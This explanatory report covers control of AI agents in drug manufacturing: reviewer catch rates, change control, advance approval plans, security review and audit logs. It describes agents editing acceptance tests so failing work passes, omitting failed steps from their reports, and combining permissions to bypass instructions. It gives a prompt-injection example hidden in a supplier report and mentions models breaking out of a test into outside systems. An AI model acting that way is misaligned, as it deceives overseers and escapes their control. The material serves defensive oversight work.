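More errors can get through with a more accurate agent if reviewers check its work less carefully. Suppose reviewers catch 140 of the 200 errors in 10,000 actions, so 60 get through. An upgrade then halves the error rate to 1%, and the reviewers stop checking properly. If they catch none of the 100 errors that the agent now makes, 40 more get through than before. The upgrade is an improvement only if reviewers still catch more than 40% of the errors. This illustrates Dreamer's warning that a tool that works 99% of the time can cause more trouble in the remaining 1%, because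 people trust it too much.

The same reasoning counts against reviewing everything. Andy Greenberg, Dreamer's colleague, told O'Connell that people predictably put less effort into checking each answer after a long run of correct ones. At two minutes each, 10,000 reviews would take 333 hours, nearly all of it spent on actions with nothing wrong. Reviewers who must review every output might approve all 10,000 with very little checking.

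Whether reviewing fewer actions would help depends on how well the company can pick out the risky ones. Suppose it selects 2,000 actions that contain 120 of the 200 errors, and the reviewers, who now have five times as long for each action, catch 70% of those errors. They would catch 84 errors and leave 116. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would be better only if the reviewers could still catch more than 42% of the errors.

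A company cannot settle this without knowing its reviewers' catch rate. The number of errors is also a crude measure, because one major deviation wrongly rated "minor" can matter more than 50 misfiled tasks. The objection is persuasive for routine, reversible actions but much weaker for serious deviations, because most factories have few enough of them for a person to investigate each one properly. For serious deviations, the remedy for reviewer fatigue is to give reviewers fewer trivial approvals.

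### Errors that look reasonable one at a time

Even an attentive reviewer with plenty of time would miss some errors. For example, people had approved every classification made by the tool that rated a packaging site's deviations too low. Bhandari concludes that some errors become visible only when somebody looks at a few hundred results together.

This is a strong argument for trend review, though it rests on a single case, described without figures by a consultant who worked on it. Such a review also needs enough data, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 10% of deviations at a company's other sites are high-risk. If a new site has 20 deviations, there is a 12% chance that none will be high-risk, so the absence of high ratings is weak evidence of a problem. With 60 deviations, the chance falls to about 0.2%, and somebody should investigate if none is rated high-risk.

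A site with 150 deviations a year would take about five months to reach 60. In that time, the company could close several serious deviations as medium or low. Trend review therefore limits how long an error can continue, but does not prevent the first misclassifications.

An unusual trend in a site's ratings may come from an error by the tool, or packaging may really be less risky than filling sterile vials. Experts could check by rerating 30 of the site's deviations without seeing the tool's ratings. Comparing sites won't reveal the problem if the tool underrates the same kind of fault at all of them. Clause 10.4 of draft Annex 22 could provide an earlier warning, because it requires regular checks that a model's input data still resembles the data the model was meant for. Reports from a packaging line that never contain the word "sterile" might have failed that check before the tool had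 rated many of them.

### Planting errors to measure the reviewers

Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to see whether screeners notice. A drug company could test its reviewers the same way by planting errors, such as an invented reference or a missing fault report.

Suppose the company plants 50 errors among the 10,000 actions, and reviewers find 35 of them. Their catch rate is then about 70%, although with only 50 planted errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. If reviewers also found 140 real errors, the company can estimate that there were about 200 in all (140 divided by 0.7) and that about 60 remain. Across the plausible range of catch rates, the number remaining could be anywhere from 31 to 115.

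If planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, an estimate based on them will overstate how well reviewers catch errors. A misspelled drug name is easy to plant and easy to find, whereas an expert needs some effort to construct a realistic gap in a search. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors.

Planting errors also makes them less rare, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. However, it puts false information in front of people who make real decisions, and a drug manufacturer must ensure that no planted error enters a regulated record. The safest way is to plant errors in copies of old cases, mix these copies into the reviewers' normal queue, and reveal each error as soon as the reviewer has responded.

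Reviewers may resent being secretly tested with planted errors. If the company uses the results to punish individuals, reviewers may protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful. The company should therefore count false alarms as well as missed errors, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error but also reject all the correct work.

### Qualifying a person for one system, version and use

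Drug companies already require operators to demonstrate that they can do a particular job. Drapeau would extend this requirement to people who review AI, and objects to training courses that make someone "AI qualified" in general. A reviewer would instead qualify for one version of one system for one use, against criteria set in advance. If any of these changed, the company would have to reassess the qualification.

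Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers can

- detect a fabricated reference;
- identify an unsupported claim about the cause of a deviation;
- recognise when the model has gone beyond its intended use;
- find an altered fact under realistic time pressure.

These tests are much better than asking whether someone "understands AI risk", because the reviewer either finds the altered fact or doesn't. The last one also tests the working conditions. If good reviewers pass with 20 minutes per case but fail with five, the factory learns how much time to allow.

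A fairly short test can identify poor reviewers. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of ten, someone who normally catches 70% of errors would pass about 98% of the time, and someone who catches 30% would pass about 5% of the time. The same test could not reliably separate a reviewer who catches 90% from one who catches 80%. Reviewers also know they are being tested, so the result shows what they can do when they are paying attention. The factory would still need to plant errors in everyday work to learn what they usually do.

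The main drawback is the repeated testing. If 12 reviewers each use two agents, and each agent has four important updates a year, the factory will need 96 reassessments, which will take 48 working days at half a day each. It could save time by giving a shorter test after minor updates, provided the supplier says what has changed.

Drapeau acknowledges that qualification also has a limit. A person supervising a sterile filling line can watch the work, but a person reviewing an agent's report sees only a finished document, which may give no reliable sign of how the agent produced it. A reviewer could pass all four of Drapeau's tests and still approve the "minor" rating, because the report omits the two weight faults. To prevent that error, the factory would have to show the reviewer the press's history, since more training would not help.

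## When does a change need approval, and may an agent make one?

A company that uses an agent has to control both changes to the agent and changes the agent makes to validated systems and procedures. Under US manufacturing rules, an agent may take actions that an approved procedure already allows and may draft a new procedure, but people must approve the draft before anyone uses it. Changes to the agent are often harder to control, because a supplier can make them without telling the company.

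### What can change an agent's behaviour

Under draft Annex 22, as published by PIC/S, a company must put a model, the system around it and the whole process it supports under change control before using the model. The company must document every later change, decide whether to retest the model, and fully justify any decision not to retest.

This requirement also covers physical objects that the model uses as input. If the tablet factory switches from white tablets to pale yellow ones, it may have to retest the camera that rejects chipped tablets, even though the software hasn't changed. A new form could affect the deviation agent similarly. If the form moves the tablet weights into an attached spreadsheet that the agent does not open, the agent will rate weight faults without the weights.

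Burugupalli and colleagues list triggers that suit agents better. In their worked cases, a company would revalidate after material changes to data sources, models, prompts, tools, permissions, intended use or orchestration (how work is divided among an agent's components). The table applies these triggers to the tablet factory and adds two more, stored memory and use at a new site. The retests are suggestions, since neither VITAL nor the draft annex is this detailed.

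| What changes | Who can see the change | Suggested retest |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier; the factory only if the supplier announces the change or labels its versions | Complete runs on all the test cases, with separate results for major deviations |
| Instructions | The factory, for those it wrote; the supplier, for those built into its service | All the test cases after a rewrite; after a small edit, a fixed sample plus cases that the edit should affect |
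| Tools | Whoever maintains the tool, often another department or supplier | A script for the tool, then complete runs that use it |
| Permissions | The factory's system administrators | Scripts that attempt forbidden actions; a new risk assessment if the agent can now alter more records |
| Retrieved documents | The staff who maintain the database, though they may not notice gradual growth | Monthly search tests; an immediate retest after a bulk import or a new search index |
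| Stored memory (notes that the agent saves from one task and reads in later ones) | Only someone who opens the memory | The same test cases with and without the new notes |
| Coordination between agents | The developers who connected them | Complete runs through all the agents, with a check on each hand-off |
| Use at a new site | The quality units at both sites | Cases from the new site, before anyone there relies on the agent |

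Changing an agent's permissions may take an administrator a few seconds and still matter more than changing its model. If an agent that could only recommend a rating can now close cases, a mistake that a reviewer would have caught can end an investigation. Using a system at a new site can also make it unreliable, even if nobody alters the software, as happened with the tool that underrated a packaging site's deviations.

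Retesting the agent after every closed case would be excessive, because the factory closes about three a week and one more routine case will rarely affect many answers. A revised guideline on how to rate deviations could affect every answer, so the factory should put each document of that kind under change control.

Changes can also interact. Suppose one team tests new instructions with the old model while another tests a new model with the old instructions. If both tests succeed and the factory installs both changes on the same weekend, it will be using a combination that nobody has tested.

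The draft annex also requires configuration control, with effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. This is fairly easy for the parts of the agent that the factory holds, because software can compare the instructions, tool list and permissions with the approved versions every night and raise an alarm if anything differs. The factory cannot do the same for a model that runs on a supplier's computers.

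### When a supplier updates the model

Drapeau calls a change-control trigger that the customer cannot observe "a hope", and argues that the company has to address the problem in its contract before it can write a procedure. A useful contract for the tablet factory would require the supplier to

- label each version of the model and leave it unchanged;
- announce changes to its built-in instructions and safety filters too;
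- keep the old version running while the factory tests the new one;
- give notice before retiring a version.

If the supplier gives 60 days' notice and the factory needs 90 days to validate a replacement, the factory will have no validated agent for 30 days. Staying on an old version only postpones revalidation.

The proposed revision of Annex 11 would strengthen the rules on overseeing suppliers, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. But a small factory may have little power to negotiate with a large AI company. If the supplier refuses these terms, the factory has to check for changes itself.

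The factory could run the agent on the same 200 old cases every week. If the agent normally gets about eight (4%) wrong, the factory could investigate whenever it gets 15 or more wrong. Assuming the errors are independent, this would cause a false alarm in about 1.5% of weeks. If an unannounced update doubled the error rate to 8%, each weekly test would have about a 64% chance of raising the alarm. The test can therefore help catch a large decline within a few weeks, but the agent could rate several real deviations in the meantime. A smaller decline, or one limited to a rare type of fault, could go unnoticed for much longer.

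An announced update is easier to assess because the factory can run the old and new versions on the same cases and ask an expert to examine only those where the outputs differ. If 14 of 200 cases differ, the expert reads 14. The comparison will not reveal errors that both versions make, but the factory already accepted those when it validated the old version. The factory should also run the old version twice to measure how often its output changes without an update.

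An update that improves the average result may still need work. The new model might make fewer rating errors overall but more on major deviations, or write reports too long for reviewers to finish in the time they have.

### When the model disappears

A supplier may also have to withdraw a model at short notice. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. A long contractual notice period would not have kept the models available.

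If the tablet factory's agent had run on one of them, the factory's investigators could have handled its deviations by hand, because at 150 a year there would have been about eight during those 19 days. A company with 10,000 a year across many sites would have had about 520.

Burugupalli and colleagues propose that companies keep a register of every outside model, tool and data source, with a fallback for each. A fallback should not be vulnerable to the same event as the component it replaces. In the 2026 withdrawal, a company that used one of Anthropic's two withdrawn models and kept the other as its backup would have lost both.

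A model from another supplier is a better backup, but the factory would have to test it in advance with the same instructions and tools, and retest it whenever those change. This could nearly double the testing. If the software automatically switches to an untested backup, the factory has made an unapproved change. A model that the factory downloads and runs itself would stay available whatever happened to the supplier, though it might perform worse and the factory would have to maintain it.

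For a small factory, the best fallback is probably its own staff, provided they stay in practice. Investigators could rate every tenth deviation without the agent, which would also let the factory regularly compare their ratings with the agent's. When the model is available again, the factory should confirm that it is the same version and rerun the test cases before using it.

### An action or a change to the rules?

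Changes that the agent makes raise a different problem, because the company chooses how much access the agent has. Under 21 CFR 211.68(b), a company must control its computer systems so that only authorised personnel institute changes to master production records or other records. Personnel in these rules means trained people, so an agent cannot authorise a change. It can probably carry out a change that an authorised person has approved, just as ordinary software copies an approved value into a new batch record, but the rule does not address this directly.

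Under section 211.100(a), a change to a production procedure needs the same approvals as the procedure itself. Section 211.100(b) requires staff to follow the approved procedure and to record and justify any deviation.

These rules do not prevent an agent from acting within an approved procedure. In practice, a step the agent takes can be treated as a change if it alters how people or software will handle the next case. Rewriting the rule for when to open inspection tasks is therefore a change, even if the edit is a single digit, but opening one inspection task is not.

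The FDA addressed a mistake of this kind, made by people, in its *Cosmetic Solutions, LLC* (2024) warning letter. After a batch crystallised as it cooled, the firm widened the target temperature range beyond its preset limits for that batch and later ones. It also added a heating step to a later batch. It followed its change control procedure for neither change. Widening the range once, with a record and a justification, could have been a deviation. Continuing to use the wider range made it a process change, which needed approval.

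An agent with access to the temperature settings could do the same thing in seconds and write a sensible explanation. Even if the explanation were right, the firm would lack evidence that the wider range was safe for the product.

A firm has to do more than undo an unapproved change. Cosmetic Solutions revised its procedure and considered the matter closed, but the FDA disagreed because the firm had not assessed how the changes affected the drug or whether it had made similar changes to other products. If the tablet factory discovered that its agent had altered a setting, it would likewise have to find the affected batches and look for other alterations.

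### Three cases at the tablet factory

**Opening a task.** The factory's approved procedure could require an inspection of the powder feeder whenever a press makes tablets outside the weight limits, and could authorise the agent to open the inspection task. The agent would then be acting within the procedure. Under the broad reading of the FDA's letter to Purolea, a person might still have to clear the task before a technician acts on it.

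However, the wording of the task could turn it into a change. Suppose the approved feeder speed is 30 to 40 revolutions per minute and the agent writes, "Set the feeder to 44." A technician who follows the instruction will run the press outside its approved range. The factory can prevent this by letting the agent choose from a list of approved tasks and fill in only the press, the fault and the deadline.

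**Changing a classification rule.** Suppose an approved rule allows weight faults to be classed as "minor" if they last less than 15 minutes. The agent finds that reviewers have often rated 18-minute faults as minor too, and raises the limit to 20. This changes how the factory will treat every later fault that lasts between 15 and 20 minutes, so it needs approval before it takes effect.

A fixed rule is at least easy to test. The factory can apply the old and new limits to 400 past weight faults and list every fault whose class changes. If 30 would move from "major" to "minor", an expert can read all 30. The frequent "minor" ratings alone are weak evidence for the new limit, because the reviewers may have been copying the agent's suggestions.

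The agent could have the same effect without changing the rule. If it saves a note in its memory that reviewers usually accept "minor" for faults under 20 minutes, it may start rating those faults as minor. The approved rule would still show 15 minutes, so an inspector who read only the rule would not know that the factory's practice had changed. The factory should treat any note that can influence later ratings as a change to the rules, or clear the memory after each case.

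**Editing an approved procedure.** The agent may draft the edit requiring operators to check the feeder every 30 minutes instead of every hour. It should write the draft in a separate file, using an account that cannot alter the approved text. The production department and the quality unit then review and approve the draft.

The reviewers need ordinary software to compare the new version with the current procedure and show every word that differs. A language model that rewrites a whole page to change one number may also drop a sentence about when to stop the press. If the reviewers see only the agent's summary of its edits, they may unknowingly approve the omission.

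After approval, software could publish the new text automatically, provided the text is exactly what people approved and operators have already received any training they need. The factory should later check whether the change worked. The FDA asked Cosmetic Solutions to include such checks in its change management. The factory could compare the number of weight faults in the three months before the edit with the number in the three months after.

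### Agents that edit validated software

A coding agent may alter software that the factory has already validated, such as the program that calculates each batch's yield. The code it writes is usually ordinary software with fixed behaviour, so the factory can test it with conventional scripts, even if the agent would write it differently on another day. A coding agent is therefore easier to control than an agent that rates deviations, as long as the coding agent works on a copy of the software and cannot install its own code.

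A coding agent should also have no permission to alter the acceptance tests, and a person should write or check the expected results independently. If a yield calculation fails a test, the agent could correct the calculation or edit the test so that the wrong answer passes, and the report would look clean either way.

An agent can make more edits than a reviewer has time to check properly. A programmer who asks for one corrected formula may receive changes to 40 files, and a reviewer with an hour has 90 seconds for each. The factory could limit the agent to the files named in the change request and automatically reject edits to any others. A change that does require editing 40 files is large enough to need its own plan.

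Approval is harder to get when a repair is urgent. If the yield program fails during a night shift, the agent may be able to repair it in minutes, while the people who could approve the repair are asleep. The factory can permit the agent in advance to restore the last approved version, because it has already tested that version. New code should wait for approval. In the meantime, operators can calculate the yield by hand and have a second person check it.

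### Who wrote the change, and who approved it?

Companies usually have someone other than a change's author approve it, because people tend to overlook errors in their own work. The FDA's 2018 data integrity guidance also recommends giving the power to alter files and settings to people who are not responsible for the content of the records.

An agent can make a change's author and approver look more separate than they are. Suppose an engineer asks the agent to raise the limit for minor faults to 20 minutes, reads the result and approves it. The record lists the agent as author and the engineer as approver, but the engineer both requested and approved the change. For approval purposes, the factory should count whoever requests a change as an author and require someone else to approve it.

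A second agent could not give the approval, but it could help by listing other procedures that mention feeder checks, or by searching for past cases that are evidence against the change. The approver could then consult more than the first agent's reasons.

Burugupalli and colleagues also recommend testing whether an agent can get around its instructions by combining actions that the company permits individually. At the tablet factory, an agent might have permission to create document templates and to choose the default template for new deviations. With both permissions, it could remove the question about a press's fault history from every future report. When the factory grants an agent a new permission, it should consider what the agent could do by combining that permission with those it already has.

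### Approving changes in advance

Approving each change separately can be slow, so the FDA lets device makers seek approval for some changes in advance. The maker submits a *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) when it applies to sell a device or to change one already on sale. The FDA described this approach for AI devices in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave it an explicit legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

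Without a plan, a maker generally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under section 515C, it does not need to apply again if the change is consistent with a plan that the agency has already authorised. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, recommends three parts:

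- a description of the specific changes the maker plans to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, with acceptance criteria set in advance;
- an assessment of their benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks.

Suppose a program looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Its plan could allow the maker to retrain it on images from two new types of scanner. The protocol might require the new version to find at least 92% of pneumonias in 1,000 images not used to train it, and to do no worse than before on images from the older scanners. If the new version finds only 90%, the maker cannot release it under the plan.

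Changes made under a PCCP must stay within the device's original intended use, according to *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), published by the IMDRF, an international forum of medical device regulators. The pneumonia program could not start looking for lung cancer under its plan. Revising the plan itself will usually require a new authorisation. The document is not binding, and some countries do not accept PCCPs.

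A maker that departs from its plan also risks seizure or an injunction, because the FDA warns in its guidance that a deviation would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded. For the highest-risk devices, the agency must refuse a plan if the maker's production methods or controls do not meet FDA quality rules, so advance approval depends on the company already having reliable change control.

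Some of these limits may loosen slightly. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance on plans for other devices would let makers of some moderate-risk devices use a plan to add a compatible component or, for a test, a new genetic variant (Medmarc, *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2026). The draft was still not final in September 2026, although it was among the FDA device centre's priorities for that year (Scott, Prebula and Kontos, *AI as health care*). In October the agency made it a priority for the next 12 months to finalise its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life (Taylor, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, 2026). The FDA had also asked in August for views on monitoring devices that use generative AI.

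### Changes to approved drugs

Section 515C applies only to devices, so the tablet factory cannot obtain a PCCP for its deviation agent. Drug makers instead follow 21 CFR 314.70 when they change what the FDA has approved. The procedure depends on how likely the change is to harm the drug's quality in a way that could affect its safety or effectiveness.

| Potential for harm | What the company must do | Example |
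|---|---|---|
| Substantial | Get FDA approval before distributing drugs made with the change | Most changes to the tablet's formula |
| Moderate | Notify the FDA and wait at least 30 days | Some changes to the container that do not affect quality |
| Moderate, but of certain listed kinds | Notify the FDA; distribution may start once the agency receives the notice | An added test that gives more assurance of quality |
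| Minimal | Describe the change in the next annual report | Replacing most equipment with the same design |

During the 30 days, the FDA can tell the company that the change needs approval first.

This duty applies to conditions established in the drug's approved application. The deviation agent is unlikely to be one of them, so changing its model would probably need only the company's own approval. The agent's edits to a procedure might need more. If the application states how often operators check the feeder, the factory would have to work out which grade applies before changing the interval. The change would need the quality unit's approval in addition to any required FDA notice or approval.

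Section 314.70(e) lets a company seek a form of advance approval by submitting a protocol that describes the tests and acceptance criteria for a specified type of manufacturing change. If the FDA approves the protocol, the company may be able to use a less demanding reporting grade when it later makes the change. The company still reports each change to the FDA, whereas a device maker with a PCCP need not make a new submission.

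### Could an agent adapt within approved limits?

The FDA's guidance on PCCPs for medical devices covers changes that software makes automatically, including continuous learning, as well as changes that people make. Advance approval can therefore work in principle for software that adapts during use. The EU's draft Annex 22, which covers drug manufacturing, is stricter and excludes such software from critical applications.

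An agent whose search order varies from day to day does not need this kind of plan, because its model, instructions and permissions have stayed the same. Its original validation should cover that variation. The difficulty begins when the agent's experience in one case changes how it handles the next.

Advance approval works well if the agent chooses from settings that people have already tested. The factory's procedure could allow feeder checks every 15, 30 or 60 minutes and specify when each interval applies. If the evidence supports all three, the agent acts within the procedure when it chooses one. Similarly, under the rule on approved drugs, a company need not notify the FDA of variations that the application already provides for.

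An agent that writes its own notes or instructions is much harder to cover in a change plan. IMDRF expects a plan to describe changes specifically enough for regulators to assess them, and nobody can describe notes that the agent has not yet written. A company could reasonably specify a test that every new note must pass, but a single test would be poor protection against a long series of changes.

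If the factory accepts any change that lowers the agent's accuracy by no more than one percentage point from the previous version, an agent that starts at 95% could fall to 85% after ten accepted changes. The factory should compare each version with the original instead. IMDRF likewise expects makers to assess the impact of each planned change and, where possible, the cumulative impact of all of them.

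Frequent proposals also make it more likely that a harmful change will pass the test by luck. If each harmful change has a 5% chance of passing, and the agent proposes 50 of them in a year, the chance that at least one will pass is about 92% (1 − 0.95^50). A person proposing two a year would rarely cause this problem. The factory could make the test stricter, but the test would then need more cases.

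It would soon run out of them, because it gets only about three new deviations a week. Testing every weekly change on the same cases would gradually overfit the agent to those cases.

Local learning makes change control harder. IMDRF allows for plans under which devices adapt differently at different hospitals, although some countries may not permit this. If a drug company let its agent adapt separately at 12 sites, it would soon have 12 different agents, and evidence from one site would no longer fully apply to the others.

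For agents that update their own decision rules, Burugupalli and colleagues require validation throughout the agent's life but do not specify how often to retest. For now, the tablet factory could let the agent propose lessons but not apply them. Every three months, staff would read the proposals, combine the useful ones into a new version, and test and approve it like any other change. Because the agent might repeat a known mistake before the next release, the factory should send cases of that type to an investigator until then.

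## What security review and what records do agents need?

Permissions and change control protect a factory only if the agent cannot bypass them. Before the tablet factory lets its agent access regulated records, someone has to work out what the agent could reach if one of its limits failed. The factory also needs a log written by software outside the agent, because the agent's own report may leave out what went wrong. Existing rules require most of this, but regulators wrote them for human users.

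### Reviews that the rules already require

Part 11, the FDA's rule on electronic records, requires companies to limit system access to authorised individuals. Under the eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, they must also use authority checks so that only those individuals can sign a record, alter it or perform the operation at hand. The rule doesn't specify how to document these checks. Suitable evidence would be a procedure for granting access, a current list of accounts and permissions, and test results showing that the system blocks actions an account isn't permitted to perform.

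The version of Annex 11 in force in Europe dates from 2011, according to Clinical Pathways' *EU Commission Releases Draft Annex 11* (2025). It tells companies to restrict access to authorised persons and to record each time they grant, change or cancel it. Under the July 2025 draft revision, reproduced in Part 11 Solutions' *EU Draft Annex 11*, managers would also regularly confirm that each employee still needs their access, and companies would periodically check that their firewall rules were as strict as practical. Critical systems facing the internet would need regular penetration tests, in which authorised testers try to break in.

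The revision is running late, which makes it uncertain. In *European GMP Regulations*, Paris (2026) reported from an industry conference that the drafters had sorted about 2,900 comments by April and expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. EMA planned to send the Commission a final text by the end of 2026, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

The most detailed security rules apply to connected medical devices. Since March 2023, Section 524B of the US drug and device law has required their makers to submit security information with most marketing applications. The section covers any device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to an attack. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) explains what information to submit.

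| Rule | What the company examines | Typical documents |
|---|---|---|
| Part 11 | Who can use the system, alter records and sign | Access procedure, list of permissions, test results |
| Annex 11 (2011) | Who has access | Record of access granted, changed and cancelled |
| Draft Annex 11 (not in force) | Accounts, firewalls, internet-facing systems | Account reviews, firewall reviews, penetration test findings |
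| Section 524B (connected devices only) | How an attack could harm a patient | Threat model, risk assessment, list of software components, security tests, plan for handling new vulnerabilities |

The tablet-factory agent is not a medical device, so the factory doesn't need the last set of documents. It should still write a threat model, which describes who might attack the agent, how and why. The FDA's guidance also says that software may pose a serious security risk even if a malfunction would do little harm, and the same is true of agents. In the agency's example, an unconnected thermometer needs few security controls, but one that is connected to a network or helps to control a safety-critical process needs more. Similarly, an agent that is only meant to summarise old cases needs closer scrutiny if its account can also edit them.

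### What could the agent reach?

VITAL's risk score counts what an agent could do if a control failed, so a security review has to trace how the agent could do it. Burugupalli and colleagues name tools, passwords, network connections and links to other agents as possible routes. A review of the tablet-factory agent might find these:

| What fails | What the agent could then do | What would still limit the harm |
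|---|---|---|
| The instruction not to close cases | Close any case that its account can close | An account without permission to close cases |
| Password storage, leaving a technician's password in a file the agent can read | Act as the technician, and perhaps sign | A second login step, such as a code sent to the technician's phone |
| The search tool, which turns out to accept editing commands | Alter or delete old cases | A read-only copy of the database |
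| The firewall | Send deviation reports to an outside address | A separate list of permitted addresses on the agent's computer |

The first row is the easiest to get wrong because people can mistake a written instruction for a control. Burugupalli and colleagues want companies to enforce security limits whether or not the model follows its instructions. The incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems supports this recommendation.

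A limit on the number of actions an agent can take is easy to add but often overlooked. At ten actions a minute, an agent could alter 4,800 records in an eight-hour night. A limit of 20 changes in any 24 hours would reduce that to 20, and would rarely interfere with normal work because the factory has only about three deviations a week.

### Accounts, keys and an off switch

The agent needs its own account to keep the records clear and to let automatic logout work. Draft Annex 11 would require systems to log out inactive users, but an agent working in a technician's session would keep that session active all night.

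The draft limits users to the access their job requires (*least privilege*) and denies administrator rights to people who do GMP work (*segregation of duties*). The agent should therefore be unable to create accounts or change system settings. Acharya would also give agents limited write access by default, and argues that under Part 11 they cannot finalise changes to validated systems without an authorised electronic signature. Part 11 doesn't specify which changes need a signature, but the default is sensible.

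Least privilege is harder to apply to read access. The agent needs the maintenance database to find the press's earlier weight faults, but if it can read everything, so can an attacker who takes control of it. The factory could limit the agent's access in that database to the fault history of the press named in the deviation.

The draft's rules on proving identity don't suit agents well. They don't allow a token or smart card as the only proof if another user could use it, but software often identifies itself with a digital key that works for anyone who copies it. The factory could issue keys that work on only one computer and expire within an hour. Better still, a separate program, often called a gateway, could hold the key so that the agent never sees it. The gateway would compare each request with a list of approved tools and pass on only those the list allows.

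Staff can also stop the agent without its cooperation by cancelling the key at the gateway. Burugupalli and colleagues recommend testing whether pause and termination controls still work during long runs. The factory should also check the records after such a test. If somebody stops the agent after it opens an inspection task but before it links the task to the deviation, a technician may find an instruction with no explanation. The gateway could list unfinished actions for a person to complete or cancel.

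### Prompt injection

A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. A sentence in a document can therefore change what an agent does, as if it were an instruction from the company. This is called *prompt injection*. An attacker who can put text where the agent will read it can do this without a password.

Suppose the firm that services the factory's powder feeders attaches a report to a deviation record. The report contains an instruction, in white text on a white page, for any AI tool to blame weight faults on the operator. A person reading the report won't see the instruction, but the agent may follow it and rule out the feeder as the cause.

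Filters can catch some of these attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Burugupalli and colleagues describe two research systems that work differently. Task Shield restricts an agent to actions that the user's task requires, and GuardAgent turns written safety policies into code that checks what the agent does. Neither was designed for regulated drug work or specifies what evidence a company should keep for an inspector.

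Part 11 already requires companies, where appropriate, to check that data or an operating instruction comes from a valid source, such as a particular terminal. An agent's gateway could similarly refuse any action that the approved procedure does not call for, no matter which document prompted it.

This would prevent the hidden text from making the agent close a case or send data to a competitor, but the text could still bias the agent's recommendation, because recommending a cause is part of the agent's job. The reviewer's main protection is evidence not selected by the agent, such as the feeder's sensor readings.

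### Whose name belongs in the audit trail?

Part 11, written before software could choose its own actions, requires audit trails that "independently record the date and time of operator entries and actions". Section 11.10 doesn't specify whether an agent counts as an operator. Draft Annex 11 requires an audit trail of "all manual user interactions", and its glossary defines a user as an individual at a regulated company, so a literal reading would leave out everything an agent does.

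The drafters probably didn't intend that, since the same glossary says an audit trail should let people reconstruct how a record was created, modified or deleted. A few added words in the final text would remove the doubt. Until then, the factory should log an agent's changes at least as fully as a person's.

A person's name in an audit trail is useful partly because an inspector can look up that person's training. For an agent, the audit trail should give the version, so the inspector can find the right validation report. The name "Deviation agent" is not enough if the factory has used four versions since January. The version should cover the model, the instructions and the tools.

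The log also needs to name people, and it should record each person's role separately because "authorised by" can mean several things. One person may have started the run, another may have given standing approval for this type of action months earlier, and a third may have reviewed the result. If a new deviation report starts the agent automatically, nobody started the run, and the person who gave the standing approval becomes more important.

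### A sample log entry

The invented entry below records the tablet-factory agent opening an inspection task. It includes many of the items that Burugupalli and colleagues recommend companies log for each run.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 October 2026, 02:14:09 UTC |
| Run and step | Run 4187, step 9 |
| Account | deviation-agent-01; cannot sign |
| Version | Release 3.2 (model version M7, instructions 14, tool list 6); validation report V-212 |
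| Started by | Automatic, on receipt of deviation D-931 |
| Standing approval | M. Okafor, quality manager; procedure Q-17, section 4.2 |
| Evidence read | D-931 and six closed cases from the search at step 4; search terms and results saved |
| Action requested | Create task from template "Inspect powder feeder"; press 3; due 15 October |
| Gateway checks | Template approved; second change in 24 hours, limit 20 |
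| Result | Task C-2206 created; previous value: none |
| Errors and retries | Step 6: fault history of press 3 unavailable; two retries failed |
| Agent's stated reason | "Feeder wear was the cause in four of six similar cases." |
| Human review | Due by 08:00; to appear as a separate entry |
| Seal | Code calculated from this entry and the one before it |

The gateway writes the entry as the action happens, and the agent has no permission to edit it. The seal makes tampering easier to detect, because anyone who alters an old entry must also recalculate the code in every later one. The factory should store copies of the codes somewhere that the log's administrators can't change.

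From the entry, an inspector could see which version opened the task, who had approved such tasks, and which six cases the agent had retrieved. The inspector could then open those cases and check whether feeder wear was the cause in four of them. The inspector could also see that the agent never read the press's fault history, which would explain how it missed the two earlier weight faults.

The inspector couldn't establish why the agent carried on without the history, because the agent's stated reason is only more model output and may not be the real one. The inspector also couldn't count on repeating the run. The supplier may have retired the model or changed instructions that the factory never saw, and the database will have grown since October. The log also covers only actions that went through the gateway. If the agent had found a technician's password and used it elsewhere, that action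 would appear under the technician's name in another system's log.

### Why the agent's own account is not enough

The gateway recorded the failed attempts to open the fault history in the log, whereas the agent might not have mentioned them. Burugupalli and colleagues note that an agent ranking hospitals for a trial may similarly deal with missing data without saying so, and that a plausible result can hide this failure.

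They don't measure how often this happens. The factory could measure this for its own agent by making a file unavailable in some test runs and counting how many reports mention the missing file. It would need to repeat the test after each upgrade, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will not necessarily report its difficulties more fully.

The tablet-factory agent could write "no earlier faults found" after failing to open the fault history. This would be true, but the reviewer would reasonably conclude that the press had a clean record. Ordinary software can catch this omission by checking the report against the log and holding the report back if it leaves out a failed step.

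People's unsupported accounts can also be false, as when the microbiologist documented samples that nobody took. An agent's summary, like a worker's, can still suggest where an investigator should look, but the factory shouldn't treat it as proof that the agent followed the procedure.

### Investigating a failure

Draft Annex 11 would require companies to record every deviation in the operation of a computerised system. For significant deviations, they would also have to look for the root cause, correct it and verify that the correction worked. Finding the root cause can be the hardest of these steps when an agent is involved.

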